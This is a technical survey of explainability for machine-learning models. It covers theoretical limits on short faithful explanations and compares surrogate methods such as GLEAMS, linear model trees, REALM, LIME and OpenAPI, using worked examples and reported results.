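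A function that assigns 0 or 1 at random to each string of n bits almost never has a short explanation that is even roughly right. Rao proves that, for nearly all such functions, any explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. (Rao states this for explanations almost as long as the table, but the proof does not extend that far.) A useful trained network is very different from a random function, because it needs some regularity to predict new cases.

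### Local and global explanations

Explaining a model near one input should be easier than explaining all of it. Rao proves that for a given program length, the best local explanation is on average at least as accurate as the best global one. This follows because any global explanation can also serve as a local one.

A further theorem makes the gap look enormous by stating that a local explanation for all inputs within a distance r needs only on the order of log(L·r/δ) bits, so its length does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The proof is sound when r is at most δ/L, because the output then changes by no more than δ and a single constant is accurate enough. But such an explanation would tell a loan applicant only that very similar applicants get about the same score.

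For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the neighbourhood into cells and assumes that a short program can return the right value for each, without counting the bits needed to store those values. If we count them, the explanation's length again grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Local explanations are still shorter, because halving the width of the area to cover divides the number of cells of a given size by 2^d, which is about 1,000 for ten inputs.

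Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This is reasonable if "unrestricted" includes the hardest functions. The conclusion does not show that a particular credit model lacks a short and accurate explanation, and a lender could not cite the theorem to justify not providing one.

### Suzuki and Wang's four-way limit

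Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the comparison. They argue that four things cannot all be true at once:

- the task is complex
- the model performs well
- the explanation is short enough to understand
- the explanation is completely faithful.

They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any desired precision. A file containing the model's code and weights would qualify. They assume only that a very long explanation is not understandable, without trying to define what makes one understandable. This assumption is enough for an impossibility result.

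For an input x and a correct output y, their inequality is

-log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2·log(ℓ + 1) ≥ K(y|x) + c.

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output, and -log Q(y|x) is the surprisal of that output, which is higher when the probability is lower. The explanation is ℓ bits long, K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model. The surprisal plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the correct output, K(y|x), apart from smaller terms. The same relation holds for averages over many inputs.

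The inequality holds because a faithful explanation gives a way to compress the correct output. The explanation is enough to compute the model's probabilities, and a code that gives likelier outputs shorter codewords can then encode y in about -log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the codeword together form a program that produces y, and this program cannot be shorter than the shortest one that does. The term 2·log(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

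Suppose the shortest program for a correct answer is 10,000 bits long and the model gives that answer a probability of 2^-2,000. The explanation must then be roughly 8,000 bits long, or about 1,000 characters of plain text. People can easily read that much, so length becomes a problem only for much more complex outputs.

For a single input, the limit can never be much greater than the length of the output, because a program can contain the output and print it. The inequality therefore barely constrains explanations of classifiers. When a bank approves or rejects an applicant, the correct decision takes about one bit to state, so the inequality holds however short the explanation is.

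Applying the inequality to a million applicants at once gives a stronger limit on a global explanation, because the full list of correct decisions may have no short description. Even then, some of the complexity may come from chance. If the correct outputs were coin flips, their complexity would be high, but even the best model's surprise would be equally high, so the explanation could be very short. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that complexity and surprise can be close but argue that this is not true in general. Their limit matters more for tasks where a model can learn more of the complexity, though they concede there is little hope of computing their measure of complexity in practice.

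The inequality also applies only to completely faithful surrogates, so it does not cover one that stays within a small δ of the model. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and basing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. This advice is sensible, but for most credit or medical classifiers the long lists of pieces support it better than the inequality does.

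### Short programs and readable explanations

Rao measures complexity by the length of a program, as do Suzuki and Wang. This can be very different from the length of what a person has to read. A fixed program, such as the algorithm of Balestriero and LeCun, can compute the complete list of pieces from a network's weights, so the shortest program that produces the list is at most slightly longer than the shortest one that produces the weights. For the sum of ten squares, a short program can print all 62 billion formulas, far more than a person could read.

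Suzuki and Wang consider the related objection that a long explanation might be readable if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that such a text always has a short equivalent, so their theorem excludes it too whenever the other conditions hold. This is correct, but having a short equivalent does not make a text readable. The short equivalent of a list of pieces may be the network's weights and a program for processing them, and people already could not understand the weights.

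A function with high program complexity has no short exact explanation, because any written explanation that a computer can follow is itself a kind of program. But a short program is not always a readable explanation. Rao treats program length as the minimal mental effort needed to understand a function, but program length does not include the effort of running the program. A reader might have to carry out billions of steps of a very short program to find out whether a higher income ever lowers a credit score.

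### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a simpler argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation perfectly faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. She concludes that explanations of black boxes must be wrong in some places, and recommends that organisations making high-stakes decisions train an interpretable model from the start.

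The weak point is the word "equal", because two descriptions can give the same output for every input and still differ greatly in how easy they are to read. The formula x and the network ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) are the same function. The two-unit example network is likewise equal to its table of four pieces, and the network with 120 hidden units is equal to its ten lists of 12 pieces. In each case the second description is faithful to the first, and it would be odd to call it wrong or to deny that it explains anything.

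Part of Rudin's conclusion still holds despite this reply. If an exact and readable form exists, an organisation can use it to make the decisions without losing accuracy. The organisation might still need the original network, because training it may have been the only practical way to find the readable form, and an auditor who investigates past decisions has to explain the system that made them.

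Rudin is right that any short explanation of a network must be wrong somewhere if the network has no short exact form. By Rao's theorem, these are the networks whose shortest program is too long to read. The theorem does not show how large the errors must be or whether they occur on inputs that matter. An analyst can find out only by building a surrogate with fewer pieces and measuring its errors.

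## Global surrogates with a small number of linear pieces

A readable surrogate has to cover the whole domain with a few linear pieces. Whoever builds one must decide what shape the pieces may have, where to place them and when to stop adding them. These decisions determine how large the surrogate's errors are and where they occur.

### Dividing the domain into boxes

GLEAMS, the method of Visani and colleagues, treats the domain as a box, with a minimum and maximum for each feature. It runs the black-box model on points from a Sobol sequence, which covers the box evenly, and fits a linear model to the outputs. If the linear model's R² is below 0.95 and the box holds enough points, GLEAMS splits the box in two at some value of one feature and repeats the process in each part.

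To choose a cut, GLEAMS sorts the points by each feature in turn and keeps running totals of the linear model's errors, both unweighted and multiplied by each feature. If one linear model fits the whole box, the errors cancel and the totals stay near zero. If the slope changes, they move away from zero. GLEAMS cuts at the feature and value where a total is farthest from zero. This is fast, but that value may not be where the slope changes. For |x - 0.5| between 0 and 1, the slope changes at x = 0.5 but the first cut is at x = 0.75, so GLEAMS needs extra cuts to describe a function that two pieces could match exactly.

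Boxes are easy to read because each needs only a minimum and maximum per feature, but the pieces of a ReLU network usually have slanted sides. The two-unit example network has four triangular pieces that meet along the diagonals of the unit square. If we cut each axis at 0.5 and fit a formula in each of the four boxes, the overall R² is 0.97, but the largest error is 0.33. Each box overlaps two triangles, so its formula averages their weights. In the lower right box, the fitted formula is 2·x2 - 0.33, which gives x1 a weight of 0, although the network's weight on x1 is 1 in one triangle and -1 in the other.

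GLEAMS would accept only the upper right box and keep cutting the other three. Smaller boxes do not raise the R² along the diagonals, because the variation inside a box shrinks as fast as the error. For example, a square box centred on the boundary of the flat piece where h1 switches on has an R² of 0.75 at any size. The algorithm therefore keeps cutting until it runs out of points, which leaves rows of tiny boxes along the diagonals. The errors get smaller, but the reader has to interpret many boxes instead of four triangles.

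### Three kinds of answer from one tree

Once GLEAMS has built its tree of boxes, it can be used to answer several kinds of question without running the black box again. The weights in an input's box are the local explanation for that input.

For a global explanation, it averages the size of each feature's weight over all boxes, in proportion to their volume:

importance of feature j = sum over boxes of (box's share of the volume) × |weight of j in the box|.

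The absolute value stops positive and negative weights from cancelling. In the example network, x1 has weights of 1, 2, -1 and 0 in four pieces of equal size, so its importance is 1, whereas the plain average is 0.5. The weights depend on the units of each feature, so the importances are comparable only if the features are on similar scales. Weighting by volume gives a large box full of impossible inputs more influence than a small box that contains most of the customers.

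The third use is answering what-if questions. GLEAMS changes one feature, follows the input through the boxes it enters and reads off the surrogate's output. With the example network's exact pieces, raising x1 from the input (0.5, 0.2) lowers the output from 0.2 to -0.1 at x1 = 0.8 and then raises it to 0.1 at x1 = 1. Using only the weights at the starting point would predict -0.3 at x1 = 1. Because GLEAMS fits each box separately, its output can also jump at the edges of boxes, and a user could mistake such a jump for a threshold in the black box.

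### Results for GLEAMS

Visani and colleagues first tried GLEAMS on two simple functions that are linear within boxes, and it reproduced both almost perfectly. They then used data about wine, house sales and Parkinson's disease to compare it with LIME, SHAP and partial dependence, which measures how the prediction responds when one feature varies. For each dataset they explained an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, and a neural network with two hidden layers.

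Their main measure is monotonicity. They vary each feature of a test input in turn, keep the others fixed and record how much the model's output changes. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between these changes and the sizes of the explanation's scores, so 1 means the explanation ranks the features in the same order as the changes and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. In the local version, shown below, each feature varies only within the GLEAMS box that contains the input.

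| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | Partial dependence | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, XGBoost | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| House, XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| House, neural network | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.83 | -0.19 |
| Parkinson's, XGBoost | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Parkinson's, neural network | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

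GLEAMS did well on wine but failed on the neural networks for the other two datasets. It ranked features no better than chance on the Parkinson's data and worse than chance on house sales, even though the test used GLEAMS's own boxes. When features varied over their whole range, it scored 0.24 and 0.36 on these two networks, while SHAP scored 0.81 and 0.71.

Visani and colleagues blame the larger number of features, which makes the network's surface more complex, and expect more sample points to help. They give the number of points as 15, presumably meaning 2^15, or 32,768. Cutting each of the 15 feature axes once makes 32,768 boxes, which would leave one point per box, so adding points would help only slowly.

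Another test used models trained on only some of the features and counted how many of those features each method ranked at the top. GLEAMS found between 50% and 77% of them, and LIME found between 74% and 89%. Visani and colleagues call GLEAMS's results slightly worse but comparable, which understates the gap for the Parkinson's XGBoost model, where GLEAMS found 50% and LIME 86%. Both tests assess the ordering of features rather than fidelity, and Visani and colleagues do not report how many boxes the surrogates needed on real data.

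### Other linear model trees

GLEAMS is one of several methods that build a decision tree with a linear model in each leaf (final region). *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four others: SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. SLIM tries every cut on every feature and keeps the one that reduces the error most. The other three use a statistical test to pick a feature and then look for the best place to cut it. GLEAMS uses a variant of MOB's test.

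In one experiment the true function had four linear pieces. The weight of x2 was -8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on a yes/no feature x3 and on whether x1 was above its average. With an XGBoost model as the black box, SLIM and GUIDE needed four leaves to reach an R² of 0.987 on new data. MOB used 14.6 leaves on average and reached 0.977, and CTree used 13.5 and reached 0.956. MOB and CTree mostly split on x2 rather than on x1 and x3, which determine its weight, so a reader of their trees would see a dozen or so regions and miss the simple rule behind them. The result also depends on the black box. For a smoother model of the same data, SLIM needed 8.6 leaves on average at the same setting.

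All four methods had difficulty when a weight changed gradually. In the function x1 + 4·x2 + 3·x2·x3, with inputs between -1 and 1, the weight of x2 rises steadily with x3. SLIM reached an R² of about 0.965 with two leaves and 0.999 with about 16. This agrees with a direct calculation, in which cutting x3 into n equal slices gives an R² of 1 - 0.15/n² and a largest error of 3/n. With two slices, R² is 0.96, but the largest error is 1.5 on a function that ranges from -8 to 8.

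Curved effects also increase the number of pieces. When the function included terms such as x2², SLIM with linear leaves needed 20 leaves on average, and 61% of its cuts only followed the curve of a single feature. With splines (flexible curves) in the leaves, it needed about two and still reached an R² of 0.93. The reader then has to read plotted curves instead of weights, but two sets of curves are probably easier to understand than 20 linear formulas.

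Small trees can also be unstable. When Herbinger and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times with fresh data, SLIM's tree for the function with x2·x3 had between 2 and 14 leaves at one setting. The number of leaves varied less for MOB and CTree at that setting. Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups and MOB or CTree for gradual interactions, but suggest that a tree may be the wrong choice when interactions are gradual. They also suggest considering an additive model with a few two-feature terms, which could represent x2·x3 directly.

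### Choosing all the pieces together

Tree-building algorithms choose one cut at a time and never revise earlier cuts. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar, 2018) chooses all the cuts together, but it cuts the range of the black box's output instead of the input features. For example, one region might contain every house that the model values between 19,000 and 26,000 dollars. If the inputs in a region fall into separate groups, a clustering algorithm can divide the region further.

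This makes the search manageable because the data can be put in order of output, and every band is then a run of neighbouring points. Let error(m, n) be the error of the linear model fitted to points m to n, and best(n, k) the smallest total error for the first n points in k bands. Then

best(n, k) = smallest value over m of [best(m, k - 1) + error(m + 1, n)].

The formula uses dynamic programming. For each possible starting point of the last band, it looks up the best way to divide the earlier points, which avoids checking every combination of cuts. When each band has a constant instead of a linear model, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of data points.

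Ahuja and colleagues prove that the result has the lowest possible average error on the training data among partitions of this kind. They also prove that, with enough data and no further clustering within the bands, the expected squared error on new inputs is very likely to be close to the lowest achievable with the same number of bands. Both guarantees compare the surrogate only with others of this kind, so if no set of four bands fits the black box well, the surrogate will fit poorly too.

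They tested surrogates with four regions on a random forest, another combination of many decision trees, that predicts house prices in Boston.

| Surrogate | Mean squared error against the forest | Against actual prices |
|---|---|---|
| One linear model | 16.79 | 21.78 |
| Decision tree with four constant leaves | 21.17 | 37.27 |
| Four clusters of similar houses | 8.80 | 11.32 |
| Four price bands of equal size | 5.76 | 15.10 |
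| Four optimised price bands | 3.40 | 10.05 |

The optimised bands match the forest best, but the comparison is unfair because the user has to run the forest to find out which band a new house belongs to, and knowing the band already tells the user roughly what the forest predicted. The example network's output ranges from -0.5 to 2.5. Dividing that range into four equal bands and using each band's midpoint as the answer, with no weights, would give an error of at most 0.375, less than half the largest error of the best single linear formula.

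Narrower bands would raise fidelity but make the explanation worse. When the output barely varies within a band, a constant approximates it well, and the fitted weights shrink towards zero unless the inputs in the band happen to lie close to a flat surface. The four clusters of similar houses are a fairer test because a user can assign a new house to a cluster without running the forest. Their error is half that of the single linear model but more than twice that of the optimised bands.

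Optimising the cuts also matters less on a larger dataset. For 20,640 Californian districts, the exact search would have taken three days, so Ahuja and colleagues used an approximate version that took 700 seconds. The resulting surrogate's error against the forest was 0.076, compared with 0.084 for bands of equal size.

### Grouping a network's own pieces

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, start from the many linear pieces of a ReLU network and merge them into a chosen number of groups, which they call regimes. Their method has three stages:

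1. They train a student with one wide hidden layer, mainly to reproduce the outputs of the deep teacher network.
2. They record the student's activation pattern for each training example and cluster the patterns into K regimes.
3. They fit a linear model, called an expert, in each regime. A separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, learns to predict an input's regime from its features.

The expert's weights explain the prediction, and the gate's weights explain why that expert was relevant. The first two stages need only the teacher's outputs, not its weights.

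Two inputs with similar activation patterns often have similar linear formulas, because most of the student's units contribute to both in the same way. However, the clustering counts a mismatch in a unit that hardly affects the output as much as a mismatch in a unit that dominates it.

REALM's prediction is a weighted average of K experts, and one expert usually has nearly all the weight. The weights depend only on the student's activation pattern, so for a numerical prediction the surrogate is piecewise linear. Strictly, though, it has a separate formula for each pattern, and a student with 256 units and 8 inputs can have more than 400 trillion patterns. The K experts are a good summary of the surrogate only when one of them dominates.

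REALM grew out of two earlier methods. In *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, Seo, Lin and Li (2021) cluster the numerical outputs of each hidden layer and merge the resulting cells where the network behaves similarly. They then fit linear models to the real data together with slightly altered inputs labelled by the network. They say they want a readable model to use by itself, not to explain a network in operation. SEE-Net, described by Seo and Li (2024) in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*, trains a guiding network and a readable model together. The readable model uses a linear rule to pick one of at most six classes, then applies that class's linear formula.

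On an artificial surface with five linear pieces, REALM's regimes followed the true boundaries more closely than those of either earlier method. The comparison on real data is less informative because the earlier methods sometimes failed outright. For hourly bicycle rentals, both versions of the 2021 method had average errors above 800, while a single linear model had an error of 203. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high errors to instability in their experimental set-up.

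### Stability and the number of regimes

With more regimes, each expert covers a smaller and simpler region, but a small change in the input may be more likely to switch experts. Cheng and colleagues analyse this for an idealised model in which each regime has a linear score and the highest score wins. They add random noise of size σ to each feature. Let m be the winner's lead over the runner-up and B the maximum length of the regimes' weight vectors. With r = m/(2σB), the probability that the noise changes the regime is at most

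exp(-½·(r - √(2·log(K - 1)))²).

If r is smaller than the square root, the bracket is set to zero and the limit is 100%, which is no guarantee. If r is 5, the limit is 1.5% for 10 regimes, 8.7% for 50 and 18.5% for 150.

The actual risk is far below these limits. Under the same assumptions, when r is 5, the probability that any one rival overtakes the winner is at most 3 in 10 million. With 149 rivals, the probability that at least one does so is at most 149 times that, or about 0.004%. Having many regimes therefore does little harm if the winner's lead stays the same. The more serious risk is that the lead shrinks as regimes become smaller and more alike, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves this out.

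A second drawback of using more regimes is that each expert has less data to learn from. On the bicycle data, the error was lowest with 10 regimes, at 135, and rose with more. On California house prices and on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, accuracy kept improving up to 200 regimes. *Covariate-Guided Clusterwise Linear Regression for Generalization to Unseen Data* (2026), which builds a predictor rather than a surrogate, notes that one regime is a single linear model and that very many regimes amount to a separate fit for each example.

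### Accuracy, fidelity and the gate

The table gives Cheng and colleagues' main results for tabular data. RMSE is the typical size of the error, so lower is better. For AUC, higher is better. The last column shows how well the gate recovers the regimes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Regimes | Measure | Linear or logistic model | REALM | Teacher | Gate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
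| Bicycle rentals | 50 | RMSE | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 | 0.988 |
| California house prices | 150 | RMSE | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 | 0.738 |
| Covertype | 30 | AUC | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

REALM closed roughly half the gap between the linear model and the teacher on bicycles and Covertype, and 70% of it on house prices. Its error was still 59% higher than the teacher's on bicycles and 18% higher on house prices. With 10 regimes, it nearly matched the teacher on handwritten digits. The weights for images apply to features the student learned, not to pixels, but many regimes were recognisable. For example, one contained upright 1s and another slanted 1s.

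The house price surrogate is hard to read. Training penalises non-zero weights to make the experts sparse, but the expert for the largest regime still uses all eight features. If the other experts do the same, a reader would have to read 150 formulas with nine numbers each. The gate also performs worst on this dataset, so its explanation of why a house belongs to one regime rather than another is often wrong.

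Cheng and colleagues also tested a version that uses the gate to choose the experts, which makes the gate's explanation correct by construction. Accuracy hardly changed on any dataset. It improved slightly on house prices, where the gate had recovered the original regimes poorly, so those exact regimes cannot have mattered much for accuracy. This version seems preferable for explanation, although when the gate is uncertain, it blends several experts and the reader has to combine their formulas.

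Another test of REALM replaced each expert with a constant or a fixed set of class frequencies. Performance fell on all six datasets, so the linear formulas contribute to REALM's predictions. The same test would be useful for Ahuja and colleagues' output bands, where the choice of region already reveals much about the output.

None of these results measures REALM's fidelity to the teacher. The table compares predictions with true outcomes, and the experts learn from the true labels, apart from some artificial examples that the teacher labels in small regimes. The errors still limit how far apart the two models' predictions can be. If one model is typically wrong by 142.3 bicycles and the other by 89.5, their predictions must typically differ by at least the difference, about 53, and at most the sum, about 232. Even 53 is large for a surrogate meant to explain the teacher.

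High fidelity does not guarantee accurate predictions. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found that some high-fidelity surrogates predicted the real outcomes less well than linear models trained directly on the data. Anyone who proposes a surrogate should therefore report both its fidelity to the black-box model and its accuracy on real outcomes, as Ahuja and colleagues do.

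### How the methods compare

| Method | Shape of a region | Access needed | Number of pieces | Guarantee | Error it tries to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEAMS | box | outputs for chosen inputs | as many as the R² rule requires | none between sample points | average within each box |
| SLIM, GUIDE, MOB, CTree | box | outputs on a dataset | about 2 to 33 in the tests | none on fidelity | average over the data |
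| Ahuja and colleagues | band of outputs, sometimes divided by clustering | outputs, including for each new input | chosen in advance, 4 in the tests | close to the best average for its kind of partition | average over the data |
| REALM | group of the student's linear pieces | teacher's outputs and true labels | chosen in advance, 10 to 150 in the main tests | stability in an idealised model | average against the labels |
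| Seo and colleagues | group of similar hidden-layer outputs | the network's hidden layers | depends on how cells merge | none on fidelity | average against labels and network outputs |

All of these methods work with average errors and none limits the largest error, so they don't meet Dong and colleagues' definition of completeness for any δ chosen in advance. An analyst could sometimes add this limit afterwards. If the black box is a small ReLU network and the surrogate consists of boxes, a verification program can search each box for the largest gap between the network and the linear formula. The surrogate is then complete for any δ above the largest gap found. For the example network and its four equal boxes, δ would have to be more than 0.33, or about 11% of the network's range.

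## Local surrogates fitted by querying the model

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can still build a local surrogate. They usually alter one input many times, record the model's outputs and fit a simple formula to them. LIME does this for any model, but its formula is approximate and depends on which altered inputs the analyst counts as near. For a piecewise linear classifier, a method called OpenAPI recovers the exact local formula if the outputs are precise enough.

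### How LIME fits a linear model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It first describes the input by parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of neighbouring pixels in an image. Each part has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME then takes four steps:

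1. It makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random.
2. It runs the black box on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(-D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It selects K parts with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and fits a linear model to those parts.

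The fit makes this total as small as possible:

sum over copies of (weight of copy) × (black box's output - linear model's output)².

The limit of K parts keeps the explanation short. In the general form of the method, the analyst can use another kind of readable model and replace the limit with a penalty on complexity.

A short local explanation can expose a serious fault in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. For one message, LIME's explanation gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

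Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits. First, the chosen parts cannot explain some behaviour. For example, no set of patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that is faithful there. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. LIME's formula may not match the model's output even for the original input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that nothing in the method enforces this match.

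### Neighbourhoods that cross a boundary

In the two-unit example network, four linear pieces meet at (0.5, 0.5), so any square centred on that point covers parts of all four. If an analyst samples inputs evenly from such a square and fits a linear formula directly to x1 and x2, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5 and the R² is 0.68, the same as for the whole domain. A smaller square gives the same weights and R², because zooming in on the meeting point doesn't change the pattern of pieces.

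An input just inside a piece has a correct formula, but the analyst can easily miss it. At (0.52, 0.5), both hidden units are on and the exact weights are 1 and 3. If the analyst samples from a square that extends 0.1 in each direction, the square crosses into the other pieces, and the fitted weights are about 0.60 and 1.80. Taking more samples removes the variation between runs, but the weights settle on these wrong values.

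A square that extends less than 0.01 in each direction would give the exact weights, but at (0.502, 0.5) the limit is 0.001. An input can be arbitrarily close to a boundary, so no fixed distance is small enough for every input. An analyst without the network's weights cannot calculate how close the nearest boundary is. If the distance is extremely small everywhere, the outputs differ by less than the computer can measure reliably.

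The choice of neighbourhood changes the explanation. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) finds that the sampling strategy strongly affects how well LIME approximates a nearby decision boundary, and proposes finding that boundary first and sampling around it. MASALA, a 2024 method, adapts the neighbourhood to the model's behaviour by clustering inputs for which the model follows a similar linear trend and fitting the surrogate to the cluster that contains the input being explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby alternatives. A bank that wants to know how a slightly higher income would affect an applicant needs different samples from one that wants to compare the applicant with a typical customer.

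### What LIME's weights measure

For tables of numbers, LIME by default divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. It then replaces each sampled value with 1 if it falls in the same bin as the original input and 0 otherwise. A feature's weight is therefore the difference in the surrogate's output between values inside that bin and values outside it, rather than a slope.

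Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived LIME's weights for a linear black box. They assume normally distributed features and measure closeness by the Euclidean distance between the original and sampled inputs. With enough samples, LIME's weight for a feature is the model's true weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the feature's bin, its value in the input and the kernel width. A feature that the model ignores correctly gets a weight of zero.

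The factor can also be zero for a feature that matters. It equals the average of the feature inside the bin minus its average outside, with nearby samples counting for more. For example, a feature might have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a true weight of 1, with an input value of 0.5 that falls in a bin from 0 to 0.67. LIME then gives the feature a weight of -0.11 at a kernel width of 0.5, zero at about 0.69, where the averages inside and outside the bin are equal, and 0.13 at a width of 1. The feature therefore appears to count against the prediction, have no effect or count in its favour, although the model is the same straight line in all three cases.

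A very small kernel width does not help, because almost all the samples with significant weight are then in the input's own bin. With almost no samples outside the bin to compare them with, the surrogate becomes a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero even for a linear model, because a surrogate with only two values per feature cannot reproduce a slope.

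Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to LIME's default settings and to other kinds of model. When the model being explained is linear, LIME's weights are again proportional to the model's own. For models that divide the input space into regions, such as decision trees, LIME can produce misleading artefacts.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, LIME's weight for an image patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients scores of the patch's pixels. Those scores can have the opposite sign from the local slope, as they did for x1 in the example network, so LIME's weights for images are not local slopes either.

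### No explanation is accurate everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP's sampling version, integrated gradients and the plain gradient, all amount to fitting a linear model in some neighbourhood. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction even when each is accurate for its own set of inputs.

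Han and colleagues call their main result a "no free lunch" theorem. Each linear formula has a largest error over the whole domain, and d is the smallest of these largest errors. A linear explanation is itself one of these formulas, so even if it is accurate near its own input, it is wrong by at least d somewhere in the domain. It therefore fails on any neighbourhood that includes that point. In the example network, d is 0.75, and the formula that is exact at (0.5, 0.2) is wrong by 2 at (1, 1).

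The theorem does not establish how far away the failure is or whether it matters to the user. It also guarantees no failure when the black box is linear, because d is then zero. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without choosing a neighbourhood, but that once the user has chosen one, the best explanation is the one that fits the black box most closely there.

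They illustrate this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients did best when they set the features to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best when they added small random noise instead.

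Even for a linear regression, the methods report different quantities. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, while LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If a model adds 2,000 to a house's price for each square metre, the first two methods would report 2,000 for a house of 100 square metres and the other three would report 200,000. Both figures are correct, but a user who mistook one for the other would badly misjudge how much an extension adds to the price.

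A local slope is evidence about the model's behavior at other inputs only if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the black box could be any polynomial, its output and gradient at one point are consistent with every pattern of labels at any finite set of other points. If the function's gradient is known to be bounded and to change smoothly, the gradient at one point does narrow the possibilities.

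### Recovering the exact formula from outputs

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) solves the problem of neighbourhood size for classifiers that compute piecewise linear scores and turn them into probabilities with softmax. Its method, OpenAPI, needs neither the model's weights nor its training data.

Softmax hides the scores but not the differences between them. If p_c and p_k are the probabilities of classes c and k, then within one linear piece

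ln(p_c / p_k) = w·x + b,

where w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b is the difference between their constants. With d features, this formula has d + 1 unknown numbers. Each query gives one equation, so d + 1 inputs from the same piece are enough to solve for all of them.

The inputs may come from different pieces, in which case the equations still have a solution, but it is almost certainly wrong. To check for this, OpenAPI adds one more input. If a single formula satisfies all d + 2 equations, it accepts that formula. Otherwise it halves the width of the neighbourhood, which is a hypercube, and samples again.

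In the running example, suppose the bank's API returns an approval probability p, where ln(p / (1 - p)) = f. The analyst wants the formula at (0.52, 0.5).

| Inputs | Values of f | Formula from the first three | Its value at the fourth input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.5), (0.62, 0.5), (0.52, 0.6), (0.42, 0.4) | 0.52, 0.62, 0.74, 0.48 | x1 + 2.2·x2 - 1.1 | 0.20, so reject |
| (0.52, 0.5), (0.525, 0.5), (0.52, 0.505), (0.515, 0.495) | 0.52, 0.525, 0.535, 0.50 | x1 + 3·x2 - 1.5 | 0.50, so accept |

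The second set of inputs gives the exact formula. If the search starts with a square of side 1, six halvings are always enough to bring the square inside the correct piece, though the samples may all fall in that piece after fewer.

Cong and colleagues prove that an accepted formula is exact with probability 1. Any d + 1 of the d + 2 inputs determine a single formula, because randomly chosen points almost never make an equation redundant. If the remaining input came from a piece with a different formula, the two formulas would have to give the same value at that input. Two different linear formulas agree at most on a flat surface one dimension smaller than the input space, and a random point has probability 0 of landing on it.

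The input to be explained is not a random sample, so the proof assumes that it also comes from a continuous distribution. This excludes inputs such as (0.8, 0.4), where the example network outputs 0.5, the same value as in the flat piece. If the other three samples all fell in the flat piece, the four equations would agree on a formula with zero weights, which is wrong at (0.8, 0.4). The chance of this is about 1 in 16,000 in a first square of side 1, and for most inputs it is zero.

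### Tests of OpenAPI and its need for precision

Cong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 test images each from Fashion-MNIST and MNIST's handwritten digits. The black boxes were ReLU networks with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units, and logistic model trees, which have a linear classifier in each leaf. They used OpenBox to get the networks' true formulas from the weights.

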